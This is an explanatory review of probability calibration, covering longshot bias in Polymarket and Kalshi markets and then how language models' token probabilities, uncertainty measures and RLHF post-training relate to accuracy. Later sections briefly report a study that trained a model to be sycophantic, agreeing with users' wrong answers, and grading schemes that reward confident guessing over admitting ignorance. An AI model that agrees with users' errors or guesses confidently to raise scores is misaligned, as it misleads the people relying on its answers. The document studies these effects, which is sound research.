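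Polymarket prices below 10 cents have only small errors when read as probabilities. Dividing the loss per share by the loss per dollar gives an average longshot price of about 1.2 cents, and those shares won about 1.0% of the time. With each contract weighted equally within its price range, the largest percentage losses were at prices of 20 to 25 cents, so a study limited to prices below 10 cents would miss them. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.3% to 0.8% under all three averages.

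Returns on longshots varied widely by subject. Political longshots lost 16% weighted by contract and 46% weighted by dollar, while crypto longshots lost 15% and 13%. Sports longshots gained 2% and 18%, although both intervals include zero. Weather longshots lost 25% weighted by contract but gained 25% weighted by dollar.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also compared trading conditions:

- **Fees:** Longshots lost money in markets without fees, by 5% per contract and 21% per dollar.
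- **Locked-up money:** Losses were larger in events where Polymarket lets traders share collateral between outcomes. If locked-up money were the main cause, they should have been smaller, though the comparison is between different events.
- **Trading volume:** By dollar, the most heavily traded markets had the largest loss, at 29%, compared with 4% to 7% in the rest. More trading therefore doesn't reliably remove the bias.
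- **Habitual buyers:** The tenth of accounts with the strongest past preference for longshots made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases. They lost 22%, almost the same as the 20% that everyone else lost, so the losses don't come from a small group of unusually bad gamblers.

### What 70 cents means

Moshrefi notes that the Wall Street Journal, which has a data partnership with Polymarket, has run a headline beginning "Polymarket Bets See Over 70% Chance". Kalshi's site displays the last traded price as a percentage. How often events priced at a given percentage actually happen depends on the subject and on the time left until settlement.

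Le fitted the recalibration line to 58.7 million Kalshi trades at prices between 5 and 95 cents, separately for six subjects and nine ranges of time to settlement. The table gives some of the slopes, with the frequency that each implies for a 70-cent price if the intercept is 0:

| Subject | 3–6 hours left | 24–48 hours left | 2–7 days left | Over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 (75%) | 1.52 (78%) | 1.83 (83%) | 1.73 (81%) |
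| Sports | 0.90 (68%) | 1.08 (71%) | 1.04 (71%) | 1.74 (81%) |
| Weather | 0.73 (65%) | 0.97 (69%) | 1.20 (73%) | 1.37 (76%) |

A 70-cent political contract a week before settlement corresponds to a probability of about 83%. A weather contract at the same price a few hours before settlement corresponds to about 65%, because short-horizon weather prices are too extreme. These conversions treat the intercepts as 0, which isn't exactly true, but a method that doesn't assume a straight line found the same contrast. At 75 cents, its estimates of the true frequency were 89% in politics and 69% in weather.

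These slopes are much less certain than one would expect from millions of trades, because all the trades on one contract share a single outcome and the contracts on one election mostly settle together. When Le grouped trades by event, the standard errors were about 50 times as large as those calculated as if every trade were independent. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the data contain about as much information as a sample of independent trades 2,500 times smaller. Roughly half the variation in slopes between subjects, horizons and trade sizes was noise.

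The high slope for politics remained after this correction, and Polymarket's political contracts had a similar average slope of 1.45. But slopes within politics varied by subject and horizon, from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College and from 0.54 to 1.64 for those on the Trump administration. So the 83% is better read as a sign that the price is probably too low than as a precise correction.

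Bürgi and colleagues found no such excess in politics, where their coefficient was 0.022, below the overall 0.034 and within the range of chance. The two studies weight prices differently. Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract once a day, and about two-thirds of their prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. Le excluded the most extreme prices and counted every trade, so busy contracts had more influence. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was also higher for large trades, at 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. On Polymarket, the difference between large and small trades was not reliable.

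Le suggests that strong disagreement could keep political prices close to 50 cents, as it would in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of limited budgets. Having money locked up until settlement can add to the slope at long horizons, but not much in the last few days. Neither a fixed taste for risk nor a fixed misjudgment of small chances can explain why the slope is above 1 in politics and below 1 in weather.

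### Overconfident weather markets

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found overconfidence in Polymarket's weather contracts too. They studied 2,189 events across ten cities. Each event had separate contracts for the possible ranges of one city's maximum temperature on one day. Six hours before the day's peak temperature, contracts priced at 75 to 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Longshots priced at up to 10 cents were most overpriced 48 hours before the peak, but only by about 0.9 percentage points.

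So the favorites are overpriced, the reverse of the usual bias. Traders may trust the latest forecast too much, as Le also suggests for Kalshi's weather markets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no overpricing among weather favorites at 90 cents or more, but they combined all horizons, which could hide an error that occurs only in the last few hours.

Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible correction curve to prices up to May 2026 and tested it on 310 events in July. The corrected forecasts were not significantly better than the original prices. Most contracts were already close to calibrated, so correcting the few high-priced ones barely changed the overall score.

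A simulation that bought No whenever Yes cost 75 to 95 cents in the last 12 hours returned 51% after fees on 184 trades, with an interval from 2% to 103%. It used average trade prices and ignored the bid-ask spread, so a real trader might have earned much less. The result is therefore better evidence that Yes was overpriced than of how much it was overpriced.

### The last ten minutes of a game

Moshrefi studied 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and hockey games between March and May 2026. Prices were close to calibrated from four hours to half an hour before the market closed, but far from calibrated in the last ten minutes. In hockey, contracts trading at 10 to 40 cents almost never won, and those well above 50 cents almost always did. The recalibration slopes were 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for hockey.

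Moshrefi proposes demand for insurance as the explanation, with traders who hold the losing team paying extra for the other side to limit their losses. But that buying would raise the price of the team that is ahead, so favorites would win less often than their prices imply. In the data, favorites near the end win more often than their prices imply, which is the opposite of what this explanation requires.

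Moshrefi also describes the pattern as the opposite of how people treat lotteries in experiments, but the difference comes from fitting the curve in the opposite direction. The experiments fit Prelec's formula from the true probability to the weight people give it and get an exponent below 1, while Moshrefi fits it from the price to the win rate and gets one above 1. Reversing the curve replaces the exponent with its inverse, so in the experiments' direction Moshrefi's exponent is also below 1, as it was for Snowberg and Wolfers' horse bettors.

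Outdated offers are a simpler explanation. Suppose a hockey game is tied in overtime, and the order book contains offers to sell either team at 60 cents. A goal ends the game, but the offers stay up for a few seconds. Anyone who has seen the goal can buy the winner at 60 cents. The records then contain a burst of 60-cent trades on a team that has already won, matched by 40-cent trades on a team that has already lost. Trades like these, made after the result is known, would produce a step-shaped curve.

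Grouping trades by how long before the close they occurred can create the same pattern without any pricing error. Suppose a team is one goal behind with two minutes left. It has a 20% chance of tying the game and would then have a 50% chance of winning in overtime, so its fair price is 10 cents. If a tie extends the game by more than ten minutes, these trades drop out of the last-ten-minutes group. The group then contains only trades from games in which the team failed to tie and lost, so contracts correctly priced at 10 cents appear never to win.

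A correction based on trades from the game's last ten minutes couldn't be used live, because nobody watching can tell in advance which trades those will be. A better test would measure time on the game clock and leave out trades made after the deciding play. Moshrefi acknowledges that other mechanisms are possible and that separating them would require order-book and trader data. Le's much broader sample of Kalshi sports contracts had a slope of only 1.10 in the last hour, which also suggests that the extreme pattern is confined to the very end.

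### Parlays

A parlay pays only if all its bets, called legs, win. If the legs are independent and their prices are correct, the fair price of the parlay is the product of the leg prices. Ten legs at 80 cents each give a fair price of 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 cents.

Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 Kalshi parlays with the products of their leg prices. Each parlay's legs were on different games, so they were close to independent. They were also between 30 minutes and four hours from the close, when single-game prices were calibrated. The median parlay cost almost exactly the product with two to four legs, 7% more with eight, 22% more with ten and 31% more with eleven. With the ten-leg markup, the parlay in the example would cost 13.1 cents instead of 10.7. The samples for the longest parlays were small.

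The extra cost can't come from errors in the leg prices, since the comparison uses those same prices. It could be a charge by the traders who sell parlays, compensation for their risk, or the result of buyers' enthusiasm for large payouts. Moshrefi's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Parlays also won less often than their prices implied. Those priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those at 40 cents about 30%. Moshrefi attributes this to the same markup, but the markup seems too small to explain the gap. A parlay at 30 or 40 cents probably has only a few legs, and parlays with up to four legs had almost no markup. If a parlay's price is the product of its legs' prices, and those are calibrated, it should win about as often as its price implies. The sample covers only 15 days, and a popular team can appear in many parlays at once, so a few upsets could account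 for much of the gap.

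## Token probabilities: chances of words, not of facts

A token probability is a language model's estimate of how likely a piece of text is to come next. If a prompt ends with "The capital of France is", a probability of 0.9 for "Paris" means the model estimates that "Paris" follows those words nine times out of ten in documents like its training data. This number can serve as a forecast of whether Paris is the capital only if such documents are right about France.

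### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each token in an enormous collection of text. Log loss, a version of the logarithmic score, measures its errors. This score is proper, so the model does best by giving each token its actual probability of coming next.

Suppose "the coin landed on" is followed in the training text by "heads" 60% of the time and by "tails" 40% of the time. A model that gives "heads" a probability of p has an average loss of −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). The loss is 0.693 at p = 50%, 0.673 at 60% and 0.984 at 90%. It is lowest at 60%, even if every coin was fair and writers just mentioned heads more often.

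*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for why minimizing the loss leads to calibration. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 70% to the group of texts it individually rates above some threshold, but the group makes up only 60% of real text. One way to adjust the model is to multiply the group's probabilities by a constant s and rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the gap of 0.10, so lowering s slightly reduces the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore can't have such a gap, provided it is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

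Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this from strings of text to meanings. They proved that a model's confidence in its leading answer is calibrated if and only if no rule such as "wherever the leading answer has 70%, give it less" would reduce the loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds all such improvements when the model can predict what it will answer before writing the first word, which is easier for a trivia question than for a long calculation.

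More than 650 experiments tested this on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each experiment drew 50 answers to every question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that answer was right. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer.

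On these questions, the models were calibrated about facts as well as text. But the questions were trivia and mathematics problems with known answers, and every prompt began with five worked examples. In documents like these, the right answer nearly always comes next, so predicting the text is almost the same task as predicting the right answer.

### Where text and truth differ

People put their mistaken beliefs in writing. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults believed that the Earth is flat. If those adults wrote about the Earth's shape as often as everyone else, a perfect text predictor would give the word "flat" a probability of about 10%.

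Writers also leave out what is obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the color of a yellow banana. Fiction can distort the probabilities too. Bomb threats in thrillers are usually real, so a prompt that reads like a thriller should raise the probability of text in which the bomb goes off.

Text about the future causes a different problem, because much of it consists of predictions. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of winning and nine out of ten columnists pick it. A model that matches their columns will give the team a 90% chance of winning. Always picking the favorite is the best way to be right most often, so the columnists are not making a mistake. Wagner and Abend therefore argue that researchers confuse two different quantities when they expect the probability of a predicted answer to equal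 its chance of being right.

Other facts appear nowhere in the training text. If a person's birthday is one of them, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1/365. The probability it gave to the date it writes is reasonable, but the sentence will be false about 364 times out of 365.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated model states falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. That share is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen. For example, if 20% of birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it would no longer be calibrated to the text.

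### From tokens to a claim

Even when the text is reliable, turning token probabilities into the probability of a claim takes several steps. Suppose a prompt asks whether it rained in Chicago on a certain day, and the probabilities for the first token of the answer are:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.48 |
| "yes" | 0.12 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| Anything else | 0.20 |

Counting only "Yes" gives 0.48, which makes rain look slightly less likely than not. Adding the two spellings gives 0.60. Hofweber and colleagues define credence by also dividing by the total probability of clear answers, here 0.80, which gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

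The division assumes that the remaining 0.20 would split between yes and no in the same proportions. If all of it led to sentences such as "It did not rain", the probability of yes would be 0.60. If all of it led to sentences such as "It rained", the probability would be 0.80. Some answers don't fit either group. Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" should go when the options are heads and tails.

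An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. Six tokens at 0.9 each give 0.53. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which brings this one back to 0.9. The resulting scores are not probabilities, because the scores of competing answers can add up to more than 1. If two competing answers of two tokens each have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.36, their scores are 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.3.

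*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured how normalized scores for the same answers changed with the prompt, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The first figure was usually below the models' accuracy, and the second was always above it.

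Most of the change came from the instruction rather than the position of the answer. A likely reason is that a chatbot tends to begin its reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer is an improbable start even if the model would eventually give the same answer.

The order of multiple-choice options matters too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an experiment in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

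Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the reasoning concludes "yes" in 70% of runs and "no" in 30%, and the model then gives the matching answer token a probability of 0.99. Every run will show 99% confidence in whichever answer it reached, so no single run will show the 70/30 split.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes this problem in AI judges that write an explanation before a verdict. The probabilities of the verdict tokens could not show whether another verdict had been a serious candidate, because the explanation had already determined the verdict. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, likewise describes the answer token's probabilities in reasoning models as heavily saturated, meaning nearly all are close to 0 or 1.

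Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and fitted a formula that uses six signals to predict whether an answer is correct. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the weight on the answer token's probability was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. Althoubi concludes that a high probability on the answer token predicts an error when the model reasons first. The evidence for this is limited, because a signal can get a negative weight when the other five already contain the same information. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight was negative both with and without reasoning.

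### Pooling, self-checks and agreement

**Semantic entropy** deals with competing wordings by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Another model usually does the grouping. If P(c) is the share of the answers with meaning c, then:

semantic entropy = −(sum over all meanings c of P(c) × ln P(c))

Suppose six out of ten sampled answers mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Marseille. The semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten were worded differently, the entropy without grouping by meaning would be 2.30, the same as for ten different cities. *SENECA* (2026) explains that one version of the method calculates each meaning's share from the probabilities of the sampled answers, while another counts the answers.

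Entropy measures how scattered the answers are. It is zero when they all agree and can exceed 1, so it can't be compared directly with a frequency. The share of answers in the largest group, 60% here, can be compared with one.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced **P(True)**, a way to measure a model's confidence in its own answer. The model answers a question, then receives a second prompt that includes the answer and asks whether it is true. The probability of the token "True" is used as the measure of confidence. This reduces many possible wordings to two options, but the result is still a token probability that depends on the prompt.

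**Agreement** is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. At a temperature of 1, a model produces each answer in proportion to its total probability across all wordings, lengths and lines of reasoning, so counting samples accounts for all three. A lower temperature exaggerates agreement because the model repeats its most likely answers more often. Small samples are also noisy. If an answer's true share is 70%, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

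Measuring agreement requires only the model's written answers, which is useful because many companies don't reveal token probabilities. Anyone can read these probabilities from models with published weights, such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. OpenAI has also offered the probabilities of the most likely tokens for some GPT-4 models, which are closed, meaning that only the developer has the weights. Wagner and Abend therefore overgeneralize when they describe token probabilities as unavailable for closed models.

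None of these methods removes the dependence on the prompt, but rewording the question can reduce it. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mapping from Meaning* with trivia questions on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They used the AUROC to measure how well semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

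Six answers to one wording of a question gave an AUROC of 0.756, while one answer to each of six wordings gave 0.803. Twelve answers to one wording did no better, at 0.801. On a second set of questions, rewording raised the AUROC less, from 0.602 to 0.620.

### How well the signals track correctness

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models. The table shows some results for the smallest Qwen3 model tested, which has 1.7 billion parameters, when it answered without reasoning. The agreement measure in the table is Deg, which scores how similar the sampled answers are in meaning.

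| Signal | AUROC, trivia | ECE, trivia | AUROC, arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Agreement | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

On trivia, every signal ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than not, but the expected calibration errors were very large. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a signal can rank answers well and still be useless as a probability. On arithmetic problems, all four signals did worse than guessing. On average across seven measures and the four open models, Deg and a similar agreement measure did best, followed by the probability of the whole answer.

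How well P(True) works depends heavily on the model. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), its AUROC on five datasets ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 for Falcon-7B-Instruct and from 0.61 to 0.75 for Llama-2-7B. Both models are old and small. Ou and colleagues found that methods based on self-evaluation worked better on the larger models in each family. For models that process sound, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that P(True) and semantic entropy generally beat measures based on token probabilities alone.

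Agreement works much better in larger models. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and found that agreement had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 on a set of mathematics problems, and between 0.81 and 0.89 on four other tests. The higher figures in both ranges came from the models with reasoning switched off.

Reasoning makes agreement among a model's answers less informative because it makes the model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would be identical. For the 8-billion-parameter model, turning on reasoning raised this chance from 38% to 51% on the mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions. The chance rose in all ten comparisons. However, the models made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so taking the majority answer remained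 about as useful.

The main weakness of both agreement and semantic entropy is that they can miss mistakes a model repeats. In a study by Tan and colleagues, cited by Althoubi, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for detecting errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples, compared with 0.88 for errors that varied.

Low agreement among samples can also mislead. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through grade-school math problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though it often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. Reading that share as the probability that the answer was right would have greatly understated the models' reliability.

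The same level of agreement can therefore correspond to very different accuracy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from law school admission tests five times each. All five answers agreed on 92.8% of the questions, or about 962. The majority answer was wrong on only about 10 questions, so unanimous answers were right at least about 99% of the time. The paper stresses that voting corrected only 18 of the 1,037 answers, but GPT-5's first answer was wrong on only about 28. Disagreement among the five answers therefore revealed most of these errors, but not the ones GPT-5 kept repeating.

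GPT-4.1 did far worse on the difficult science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when at least 80% of the model's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi cautions that this figure comes from runs submitted by members of a graduate course, who did not record which version of the model they used.

A correction fitted to one model may not help with another. Althoubi fitted the six-signal formula to Gemma 3 and applied it to Olmo 3. The formula still ranked the answers fairly well, but its expected calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a formula fitted to Olmo 3.

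## Post-training: outputs weighted by reward

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score called the reward. Further training makes high-reward answers more likely. This changes the token probabilities, so a well-calibrated base model may not stay calibrated.

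### The exponential tilt

A model trained for reward alone would do best by always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if the score was a mistake. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and train the new model to maximize:

average reward − β × sum over all answers i of πᵢ ln(πᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the base model's probability of answer i, πᵢ is the new probability, and β is the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move away from the base model's.

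Let rᵢ be the reward for answer i. Adding a little probability to that answer changes the total at a rate of rᵢ − β ln(πᵢ / pᵢ) − β. At the optimum, this rate is the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the total. So rᵢ − β ln(πᵢ / pᵢ) is a constant, and solving for πᵢ gives:

πᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ / β) ÷ sum over all answers j of pⱼ exp(rⱼ / β)

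This formula is known as an exponential tilt. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that a higher β means a weaker penalty.)

Suppose the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Weighting by reward multiplies 0.60 by exp(1 / 0.5) = 7.39, which gives 4.43, and leaves 0.40 unchanged. Dividing both by their sum, 4.83, gives new probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. At these probabilities, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model is 0.79, compared with 0.60 for keeping the base probabilities and 0.74 for always giving the first answer.

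### The likeness to risk-neutral pricing

The risk-neutral formula also multiplies each probability by a value and rescales the results. With two outcomes, both formulas add a constant to the log odds:

| | Recession contract | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 60% |
| Relative weight | 1.5 | 7.39 |
| Added to the log odds | 0.405 | 2 |
| Resulting number | 27.3% | 91.7% |

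The two weightings are alike only in form. The market's weights come from how much traders need money in each outcome, while the model's come from a training objective. Reward weights can also be far larger. With a β of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same reward gap would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

Risk-neutral probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes always add up to 1, but reward-tilted probabilities are guaranteed to do so only across the possible answers to a single prompt. Suppose a reward for agreeable answers adds 1 to the log odds of "yes", and the base model gives "yes" 50% both when asked whether tomorrow will be wet and when asked whether it will be dry. The probability of "yes" rises to 73% for each question, for a total of 146%.

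Real training also only approximates the optimum. A model can write too many different responses for anyone to calculate the sum in the formula, so algorithms such as PPO repeatedly sample responses and adjust the model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls the tilt a simplifying assumption. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers often drop the penalty, according to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026). The optimum then gives all the probability to the highest-scoring answers.

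### Rewards that favor the likelier answer

If the reward depends on how likely an answer already was, the tilt does more than add a constant to the log odds. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) shows that adding a multiple of the base model's log probability to the reward raises the base probabilities to a power. With a multiple of 0.25 and a β of 0.5, the power is 1 + 0.25 / 0.5 = 1.5. This multiplies the log odds between two answers by 1.5, turning 60% into 65% and 90% into 96%. Because the new numbers are too extreme, the recalibration line needs a slope below 1 to undo the change, in this case 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

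Human judges may produce such a reward without intending to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", in which people systematically prefer familiar text when they compare answers.

Rewarding correct answers has a similar effect. Take a group of questions on which the base model gives its leading answer 60% and is right 60% of the time, and suppose that training can't teach it which of these answers are wrong. If the new model gives the leading answer a probability of π, and a correct answer earns 1 point, its average reward is 0.6π + 0.4(1 − π). This keeps rising until π reaches 100%. It equals 1 minus the expected absolute error, so it rewards exaggeration. Only the penalty restrains the model:

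| Base probability and accuracy | New probability, β = 0.5 | New probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 92% |
| 80% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The accuracy of the leading answer hasn't changed in any row, so the model has become overconfident.

A different reward can weaken this effect. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) analyzes training that rewards a model if at least one of several attempts at a question succeeds. If β is 0.5, rewarding every correct answer would raise a 60% success rate to 92% and a 10% success rate to 45%. Rewarding at least one success in four attempts would raise them to 67% and 40%. The new reward therefore limits the gain mostly on questions that the model could already answer often.

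### Working back to the base model

Someone with access to both models can calculate the reward gap from their probabilities. In the first example, the new odds are 0.917 / 0.083 = 11.1 and the base odds are 1.5. Dividing the new odds by the base odds gives 7.39, whose natural logarithm is 2. Multiplying that by the β of 0.5 gives the reward gap of 1. If β is unknown, the same calculation gives only the reward gap divided by β.

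Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are all available in both base and post-trained versions. Markets have no equivalent of the base version, because nobody can observe the price the same traders would set if a dollar were worth the same to them in every outcome.

A closed model, whose base version is private, is more like a market. If it assigns 92% to an answer, the base probability may have been 60% with a reward gap of 1, 50% with a gap of 1.2, or 92% with no gap.

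Even with open weights, the calculation finds the reward that would make the new model optimal, and this may differ from the reward its developers used. It attributes every difference between the models to the reward, including differences caused by unfinished training or by fine-tuning on example answers.

Comparing the finished model's answers to two prompts does not isolate the effect of the reward either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested three small post-trained models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as that a professor thinks the answer is C. For options with an initial probability between 10% and 90%, a hint from a given source added a roughly constant amount to the log odds on average. This amount was positive even when the hint came from the user's dog.

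This apparent tilt may partly reflect how the base model already responded to hints, and training may also have changed the answers given without hints. Suppose a hint added 0.5 to the base model's log odds, and training then added 2 with the hint and 0.7 without it. In the finished model, the hint shifts the log odds by 0.5 + 2 − 0.7 = 1.8, although the reward gap divided by β is 2. Guo and colleagues could not separate these parts because they lacked the models' earlier versions.

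Even after the base distribution is recovered, the 60% in the example is a probability of text, not of truth, and has all the problems described in the previous section. Dividing out the reward can also discard useful information. If training taught the model which answer was right, the true probability may be closer to the tilted 92% than to the original 60%.

### Calibration before and after

OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had harmed GPT-4's calibration on question answering, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Few developers have published such comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

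Outside researchers can test open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the post-trained versions both with a plain prompt and with the usual chat format, which marks who is speaking. The averages across the six models were:

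| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The post-trained models answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities were worse by both measures. The training caused most of the decline, and the chat format caused a smaller part. The size of the effect varied widely. In chat format, the ECE was 0.11 for the larger Llama model and 0.42 for the smaller Gemma model. The Gemma model was right 58% of the time, so its ECE would be about 0.42 if it gave nearly 100% probability to every answer it chose.

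The self-check P(True) also became less reliable. Its average ECE rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the post-trained ones in chat format. On average, the post-trained models' P(True) for the same answer was 16 percentage points higher when the prompt presented the answer as their own rather than the user's.

These comparisons show that post-training as a whole harms calibration, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward. Post-training usually also includes training on example answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that found that this training and the use of AI-written examples are major causes of miscalibration.

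Post-training can also make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Cox and colleagues used the spread of 12 sampled answers to measure uncertainty in the smallest Llama 2 model. The AUROC fell from 0.875 for the base version to 0.792 for the chat version on one set of trivia questions, and from 0.778 to 0.681 on another. A recalibration line with a positive slope can't repair this, because it leaves the scores in the same order. Spreading the 12 samples over six wordings of each question recovered about half the loss, raising the chat version's AUROC to 0.836 and 0.731.

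A more direct test of a harmful reward found little effect on calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to be sycophantic, or to agree with users even when they are wrong. The model gained 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it, and gained up to 0.5 for using confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, its ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise 38% of the time (p = 0.38), so the experiment doesn't show that sycophancy training makes calibration collapse.

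The experiment doesn't show that sycophancy training is harmless either. The training was short, and the starting model often resisted sycophancy, correcting the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before the training. That model had apparently already been through post-training, so its ECE doesn't show how well a base model is calibrated. If the test questions contained no planted answers, they would also have missed any overconfidence that appears only when a user suggests an answer.

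### Grading that rewards guessing

A reward can encourage confident errors even if nobody prefers confident language. Kalai and colleagues also object to how most benchmarks grade answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarize the objection, "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

Suppose a base model guesses half the time and otherwise answers "I don't know", and its guesses are right 25% of the time. A guess earns 0.25 points on average. With a β of 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(2.5) ≈ 12.2, so the new model guesses 92% of the time. If a wrong answer earned −1 point, a guess would earn 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points on average, and the new model would guess less than 1% of the time.

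If a wrong answer loses c points and a right one earns 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose changing benchmarks to penalize confident errors more than admissions of ignorance.

This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, not why their probabilities are miscalibrated. A model could guess a birthday every time and still correctly give each date a probability of 1/365. It would be overconfident only if it concentrated its guesses on a few dates, as the model did with its answers in the earlier example where it earned points for being correct.

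Human preferences can discourage expressions of doubt too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the people whose choices trained reward models disfavored expressions of doubt, though they did not favor expressions of certainty. It also found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82.

### When to apply preferences

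A developer could avoid these distortions by training a model to give calibrated probabilities and applying preferences afterwards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) examines when this is the better choice.

Suppose getting soaked costs $3 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs $1. With calibrated forecasts, it is worth carrying one when the chance of rain is at least 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%. Alternatively, a developer could give errors on rainy days three times as much weight in training. If the true chance is q, the model does best by reporting:

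3q ÷ (3q + (1 − q))

This turns 25% into 50%, so people can carry an umbrella whenever the model reports at least 50%. The formula has the same form as the risk-neutral one.

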